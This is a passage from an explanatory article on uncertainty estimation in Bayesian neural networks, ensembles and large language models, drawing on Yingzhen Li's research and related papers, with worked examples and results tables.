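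The explanation is clearest for MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the training predictions, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights. By contrast, ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weights to zero, so the noise doesn't affect the network's predictions.

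Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant across the training data. They designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks much more robust, often about as good as averages of separately trained networks, but they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

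The HMC samples may not represent the posterior exactly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed them and found that separate runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions. Runs that had fully explored the same posterior should agree more closely. However, a proof supports the explanation based on unused weights, which does not depend on those runs.

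### Deep ensembles

The separately trained networks in these comparisons are called deep ensembles. A developer trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The developer doesn't have to choose an approximate posterior, and the copies can still disagree about an unfamiliar input.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested how well different methods could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). The score is the probability that a method ranks a random image from the other dataset as more unfamiliar than a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing would give 0.5.

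| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC beats the ensemble, but only slightly on CIFAR-100. ODIN and Mahalanobis, specialised detectors that work on a single ordinary network, detect house numbers far better than HMC does. So someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images has little reason to start with a posterior over weights. But the HMC score used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the test doesn't show whether disagreement between the sampled networks would have worked better.

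Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, treats ensembles as approximate Bayesian methods rather than competitors to them. Like other Bayesian methods, an ensemble averages over plausible settings of the weights, although it uses only a handful. Many variational methods explore only the neighbourhood of one good setting, where the networks tend to make similar predictions. Ensemble members end up in different regions and make more varied predictions, so Wilson argues that they can approximate the Bayesian average better. On this view, the success of ensembles is evidence for Bayesian averaging.

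The HMC experiments, from a paper Wilson co-wrote, partly support this. The ensemble matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did. But on corrupted images the ensemble did better than HMC because it departed from the exact posterior. Ordinary training sets each member's unused weights close to zero, so ensembles avoid the problem those weights cause.

The approaches can also be combined. In the lecture, Li describes training several mean-field networks independently and averaging them, and notes that ensembles of Bayesian networks won a NeurIPS 2021 competition on approximate inference.

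### Why epistemic uncertainty is hard to score

Epistemic uncertainty is hard to evaluate, as Li acknowledged in 2019, because a test set contains the correct label for each input but not how uncertain the model should be. Researchers therefore rely on substitute tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. If epistemic uncertainty measures a model's lack of knowledge, it should detect these inputs better than aleatoric uncertainty does.

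Bayesian neural networks often fail to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did. One reason is that each network's probabilities tend to spread more evenly across classes on unfamiliar images, which raises the aleatoric estimate.

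Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found another reason in the entropy formula. Suppose two networks give an average of 99% to "cat". Their predictions differ most when one gives 100% and the other 98%. Even then, the formula assigns 0.049 nats to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.007 to epistemic. With ten networks and the same average, the epistemic part can reach about 0.023. When the networks are confident and few in number, the formula always counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever its cause.

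Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights, treating three classes from each dataset as unfamiliar. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and aleatoric uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty for detecting the unfamiliar classes. Detection still improved as the networks grew, so the uncertainty scores did not become less useful as the epistemic estimate fell.

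An ensemble's noise estimate can also include the ensemble's own errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble to predict both a number and the amount of noise around it. The data had almost no noise in one region, but the function there was hard to learn. All the networks made similar errors, so their predictions differed little, and they predicted more noise to fit the errors. For example, if every network predicts 2 where the answer is always 5, the best-fitting noise variance is 9 and the epistemic uncertainty estimate is zero. A user would conclude that more data could not help, when the problem is that the networks have not learned the function.

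Jiménez and colleagues add that ensembles trained on the same data capture the effect of random starting points but not the effect of collecting a different dataset. They conclude that people need to understand these omissions before relying on estimates of epistemic uncertainty in high-stakes settings.

Researchers also disagree about what the estimates are supposed to measure. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. One natural meaning of epistemic uncertainty is how much the model's uncertainty would fall after unlimited new data. The mutual information in Li's lecture only estimates this reduction, sometimes poorly, because it relies on the model's own beliefs about what the new data will be.

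In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the epistemic uncertainty was 0.193 nats before the first flip. That is the correct average over all the coins the prior allows, but it can be far off for a particular coin. Unlimited flips will not reduce the uncertainty about the next flip at all if the coin is fair, but they will remove all 0.693 nats if it always lands heads.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would start instead from the decision to be made and how bad each mistake would be, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision. They also warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether to trust it, so developers have to check it against outside data. They still see some use for mutual information, because selecting training examples with it worked better in their experiments than selecting them with total entropy,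 even though it was usually a worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty.

Other researchers have proposed replacements. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses a variance-based decomposition instead. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives its measures from the loss function, and notes that many competing definitions already exist.

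*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more successful separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate, the variance across an ensemble, tracked prediction errors. Its aleatoric estimate, which was learned separately, tracked disagreement between human labellers, but only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. This fits Li's 2019 point that testing an aleatoric estimate requires labels from several experts.

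Even a successful separation depends on what the model can observe. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that a coin flip is random to someone who does not measure the throw. For someone who measures it, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the outcome follows from physics that a model could learn. Henning recommends judging uncertainty estimates by whether they help with a decision.

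Comparing methods on that basis has been difficult because researchers have used incompatible tests. *probly* (2026) introduces software that evaluates methods under the same rules on deferral, out-of-distribution detection and the choice of new training examples. Its developers have used it to compare about 20 methods, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's article *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026).

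## Does the Bayesian approach work for large language models?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It can have thousands of times as many weights as the image classifiers in the experiments above, so a Bayesian method has to be accurate without using too much memory or computation. Li's group has tried to shrink Bayesian neural networks and, more recently, to estimate a language model's uncertainty without a posterior over its weights.

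### The cost of a posterior

Mean-field inference doubles how many numbers a network has to store. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, that raises storage from 140 gigabytes to 280. A deep ensemble of five such models needs 700 gigabytes, and its developer also pays for five training runs.

A language model makes one pass for every token it writes, so the repeated passes add up too. With ten sampled networks, a 500-token answer takes 5,000 passes instead of 500.

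Ritter, Kukla and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights*, a paper Li co-wrote, tackled the storage. Their network does not store the large weight matrix W of each layer. It stores a distribution over a much smaller matrix U, whose entries are the "inducing weights", and what it needs to expand U to full size:

average W for a given U = A × U × B

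A and B stay fixed after training. To sample a full set of network weights, the method samples U, expands it and adds random noise.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary network stores a million numbers and a mean-field network stores two million. If U is 64 by 64, the new method needs about 64,000 numbers for each side of the expansion and 8,192 for the means and variances of U, or roughly 136,000 in all.

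Ritter and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and cut the stored parameters from 23.5 million to 5.7 million. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 94.7 / 4.5 | 75.7 / 19.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.9 / 1.1 | 79.3 / 6.5 |
| Mean-field on all weights | 94.1 / 0.5 | 74.4 / 4.2 |
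| Mean-field on inducing weights | 94.4 / 0.6 | 75.4 / 2.3 |
| Ensemble of inducing weights | 94.9 / 0.5 | 76.0 / 1.1 |

The last method keeps several versions of U that share one A and B. It had the lowest calibration error on both datasets and used a quarter of the storage of a single network. But the deep ensemble was 3.4 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-100 and was also the most accurate method on corrupted images.

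Mean-field inference remains overconfident even with the compression. On a small dataset with two clusters, the mean-field version of the new method still underestimated uncertainty, which rose only slightly away from the data. The ensemble version did better. The method also does not save time, because each prediction still takes several passes and expanding U adds computation.

### Uncertainty inside a transformer

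Li's next attempt targeted the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Each attention layer in a transformer compares every token with the others and mixes in information from the ones that match best. The layer computes a query and a key for each token, measures how similar the queries are to the keys, and uses the similarities to weight a set of vectors called values.

Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, noticed that one form of attention has the same formula as the mean of a Gaussian process:

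attention output = similarity(queries, keys) × values

Gaussian process mean = similarity(inputs, reference points) × coefficients

A Gaussian process also has a formula for the variance, which grows as an input becomes less like the reference points. Chen and Li use this formula to give each attention output a variance, then average predictions over ten random samples.

Applying the formula directly requires a separate calculation for each input, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the text's length. They avoid this by computing the variance from a small set of reference points that all inputs share.

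On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the method reduced the ECE from 0.052 to 0.022, and accuracy rose slightly. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the ECE fell only from 0.264 to 0.208. A simpler method, which fits an approximate posterior to the last layer alone, reached 0.024 on CoLA with almost no change in the quality of the answers, but it raised the ECE on IMDB to 0.191. Chen and Li's method was more consistent, but a model with an ECE of 0.208 is still not well calibrated.

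These were tiny models, with one attention layer for IMDB and two for CoLA. Training took about 13% longer on CoLA and 4.5 times as long on CIFAR-10 images. The larger obstacle is that the Gaussian process formula needs a symmetric measure of similarity, so token A has to attend to token B exactly as strongly as B attends to A. Standard language models don't meet this requirement, so a developer can't add the method to an existing pretrained model and would have to pretrain a new one. Chen and Li lacked the resources to do this, and they left text generation to future work.

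### The 2024 position paper and conformal prediction

Li was one of 25 researchers who argued in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) that Bayesian methods deserve more effort despite such obstacles. They claimed that Bayesian deep learning can help AI systems assess their uncertainty, learn from small datasets and adapt to new data, and that it can reduce the risk from language models' confident mistakes. Because the paper was written jointly, its wording is not evidence of Li's individual view.

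The paper gives an example of such a mistake, in which two chatbots were given the chemical structure of sulfuric acid and asked whether its name is osmium tetroxide. In January 2024, Bing Chat agreed with 100% confidence and Llama-2-70B with 90%. A single question can't measure either model's calibration.

Papamarkou and colleagues call scalability "the major impediment" to wide adoption. They cite inducing weights as evidence that Bayesian neural networks can need less memory than ordinary ones, but acknowledge that Bayesian approaches to language models are relatively unexplored. They also set the demanding standard that estimating uncertainty should take no more computing power than an ordinary prediction. Otherwise, they say, it may be wiser to use the extra computing power to make the model more accurate.

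The paper also compares Bayesian methods with conformal prediction, which turns any trained model's output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. For an error rate of 10%, conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Set aside some cases with known answers, say 99, that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
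3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a new scan 55% for benign, 35% for malignant and 10% for an artefact, the list contains benign and malignant. The guarantee holds because the score of the new case's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of the original scores. This is true even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces longer lists.

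Conformal prediction needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Papamarkou and colleagues object that Bayesian methods don't require this and can model how data depend on one another across time and space. That is an advantage for data such as weather records, but it is a weaker argument about distribution shift, the problem Li starts from. A shift breaks the conformal guarantee, but Bayesian calibration also depends on assumptions about the prior and the model, and near-exact Bayesian averages did badly on corrupted images.

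The objection is also only one sentence long. Later in the paper, Papamarkou and colleagues describe conformal prediction as well calibrated and suggest combining it with Bayesian methods.

### The Dagstuhl debate

In November 2024, Li and several of the paper's other authors discussed these problems at a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarises the talks and debates.

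Li's talk was about scaling. In the abstract, Li concedes that most Bayesian neural networks are "prohibitively expensive" compared with the large models that dominate the field, but predicts that they will not always need more computational resources than ordinary networks. As partial evidence, Li pointed to earlier and ongoing work that lowers both the memory and the number of operations below those of an ordinary network. The inducing-weights paper had reduced only the memory, so the claim about operations seems to rest on the ongoing work. Li added that the theoretical speedup had not yet shortened actual running time, and that researchers would have to design algorithms to suit the hardware.

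Li also took part in a panel with Mariia Vladimirova and Tom Rainforth on the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". One side argued that Bayesian methods must scale to language models to stay relevant. The other replied that these methods are valuable for small datasets, scientific experiments and clinical trials, and that a language model could serve as a prior. The published summary does not identify who argued each side.

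Laurence Aitchison, another author of the position paper, questioned whether pretraining needs Bayesian methods, arguing that ordinary training is equivalent to Bayesian averaging as long as the model trains on each example only once. Averaging over a posterior protects against weights that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. In a single pass, every example is new to the model, so the training loss already measures how well it predicts unseen text. The argument weakens when developers repeat data, and Aitchison saw more use for Bayesian methods in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns from a much smaller dataset.

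Li's concern remains even if Aitchison is right, because the training loss is an average over text like the training data, and a model can do well on that average while being overconfident about an unusual prompt.

The organisers thought that researchers expect too much of Bayesian methods and overlook simpler ones, such as conformal prediction and rescaling a trained model's confidence. According to their summary, participants agreed that other methods can sometimes provide uncertainty estimates. They saw updating a model on new data without fully retraining it as a more distinctive benefit of Bayesian methods. This supports the continual learning part of Li's programme more than the part about confidence.

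### Testing a language model with invented questions

Li's group has since found a way to avoid a posterior over the weights. A language model doing in-context learning learns a task from examples in its prompt. Jayasekera and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference, as if the examples updated a probability distribution over a hidden description of the task. Nobody can sample that description directly, so they measure how the model's prediction changes when the prompt contains one more example.

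The method has five steps.

1. Give the model the examples D and the real question x, and compute the entropy of its prediction. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Invent another question z, for instance by having a language model rephrase x, and get the model's probability for each possible answer u.
3. Add z and one of its answers to the prompt, ask x again and compute the new entropy. Repeat for the other answers.
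4. Average these entropies, weighting each by the probability of its answer u.
5. Try other invented questions and keep the lowest average.

In symbols, the average for one invented question is

V(z) = Σᵤ p(u | z, D) × entropy of p(y | x, D, z, u) ≥ aleatoric uncertainty

The uncertainty that remains after the extra example includes all of the aleatoric part, plus any epistemic uncertainty the example did not remove. So subtracting V from the total gives a minimum for the epistemic part.

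The coin with an unknown chance of heads shows how loose this bound can be. After one imaginary flip, the predicted probability of whichever side came up rises to two-thirds, and the prediction's entropy falls from 0.693 nats to 0.637. The method would give an upper bound of 0.637 nats for aleatoric uncertainty and a lower bound of 0.057 for epistemic uncertainty, when the true figures are 0.5 and 0.193. Jayasekera and colleagues likewise add only one invented question at a time.

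Language models do not behave exactly like Bayesian models. The order of the examples affects their answers, so the method averages over several random orders. Adding an imaginary flip leaves a Bayesian model's average prediction unchanged, since two-thirds and one-third average to a half. A language model's average prediction can shift, so the method discards invented questions that shift it too far.

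The method needs no training, but it takes a lot of computation each time it is used. With 20 invented questions and two possible answers, one real question requires 61 predictions, each averaged over several orderings.

#### Results on choosing actions

Jayasekera and colleagues tested the estimates on a game with five buttons, one of which pays out more often than the others. In each round, the program adds a multiple of its uncertainty to each button's estimated reward, then presses the button with the highest total. If the uncertainty includes randomness in the payouts, the program may keep pressing a bad button because its payouts are noisy. Using only epistemic uncertainty should avoid this, because it falls as the program tries a button more often.

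The score is regret, the average reward lost by not always pressing the best button, which here can be at most 0.2. Worst-case regret is the average over the worst 30% of runs. Using epistemic instead of total variance lowered worst-case regret in all six settings, in one case from 0.199 to 0.092. Mean regret fell in four settings but rose in the other two, from 0.035 to 0.068 and from 0.100 to 0.124. Jayasekera and colleagues caution that mean regret varies a lot by chance.

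The epistemic estimate made the worst runs less bad but did not reliably improve the average. A standard formula called UCB1, which uses no language model and relies mainly on how often the program has tried each button, had lower worst-case regret in five of the six settings.

#### Results on unfamiliar questions

The second test was out-of-distribution detection with three sets of yes/no questions: BoolQA, HotpotQA and PubMedQA. The prompt contained 15 examples from one set, and the uncertainty score had to distinguish new questions of the same kind from questions in another set. Each comparison used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 120 test questions and three random seeds. Guessing would score 0.5.

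| Examples from | Unfamiliar questions from | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.355 | 0.600 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.570 | 0.395 |
| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.712 | 0.780 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.679 | 0.471 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.382 | 0.483 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairs. But in three pairs it scored below 0.5, which means the model tended to be less uncertain about the unfamiliar questions than about the familiar ones. A hospital could not rely on a warning that was misleading in half the tests. Jayasekera and colleagues note that the sets may not differ enough in meaning for a fair test, and that the method had only 15 examples, while such detectors usually have a full training set.

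They also list more general limits. Evidence from other researchers suggests that language models stop behaving like Bayesian models when they generate long sequences. Discarding bad invented questions does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour. The method also handles only numbers or a short list of possible answers, whereas most people use language models to write free text.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* later tested the method on artificial tasks with language models of several sizes, and the results were more encouraging. In the larger models, wrong labels in the examples mainly raised the aleatoric estimate and unfamiliar questions mainly raised the epistemic one, as they should. In the smaller models, both estimates changed in every task. The paper also proposes an alternative method that estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the model's internal activations.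 Once a developer has identified the relevant parts of the network, this method needs only one altered prediction per question instead of 61.

### Cheaper alternatives

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, which adds only a few tokens to the answer. Jayasekera and colleagues warn that the reply can be unreliable because language models tend to be overconfident. That warning and the chatbot examples from 2024 don't establish how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are. A developer has to measure this for each model by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy on many questions like those it will face in use.

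Semantic entropy uses the variation among a model's answers instead of the model's description of itself. The user asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. If eight out of ten answers say that a city is Paris and two say that it is Lyon, the entropy is 0.50 nats, however much the wording differs. The method works on free text, and Jayasekera and colleagues suggest adding it to their own method. But it requires ten answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets an entropy of zero.

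Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities after training. The model computes a raw score sₖ for each answer, and the developer divides all the scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that best fits held-out cases with known answers. If two answers have scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 98%. Setting T to 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the preferred answer.

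Temperature scaling takes almost no computing power, and Chen and Li's results show that it can compete with a Bayesian method. On CIFAR-100, when they trained with randomly altered copies of the images, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.0021 to 0.0007, while their Bayesian method reached 0.0010. On CIFAR-10 without the altered copies, their method had the lower error, 0.0100 against 0.0230. On IMDB, temperature scaling made no difference. These were small models from 2023, so the results don't show which method is better for a language model.

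Chen and Li left temperature scaling out of their tests on shifted data because it is meant to calibrate a model on familiar data. Temperature scaling also does little for deferral. With two possible answers, it never changes which cases the model is least sure about, so a clinic that refers the least certain fifth of its scans would refer the same scans with or without it.

Bayesian low-rank fine-tuning estimates a posterior over only the small set of weights trained during fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two matrices of width 8 together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original, so storing a variance for each takes little extra memory. Papamarkou and colleagues list the method among the few Bayesian ones developed for language models, and Aitchison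 presented a version at Dagstuhl.

Another Dagstuhl talk supports treating only part of a network this way. Eric Nalisnick reported that a posterior over a subset of the weights gave competitive uncertainty estimates, and that extending it to all the weights had no measurable benefit. But low-rank fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, which many companies do not release, and averaging over several samples still multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. The posterior also covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning, so if the frozen weights encode an error from pretraining, every sampled version of the model may repeat it with the same confidence.
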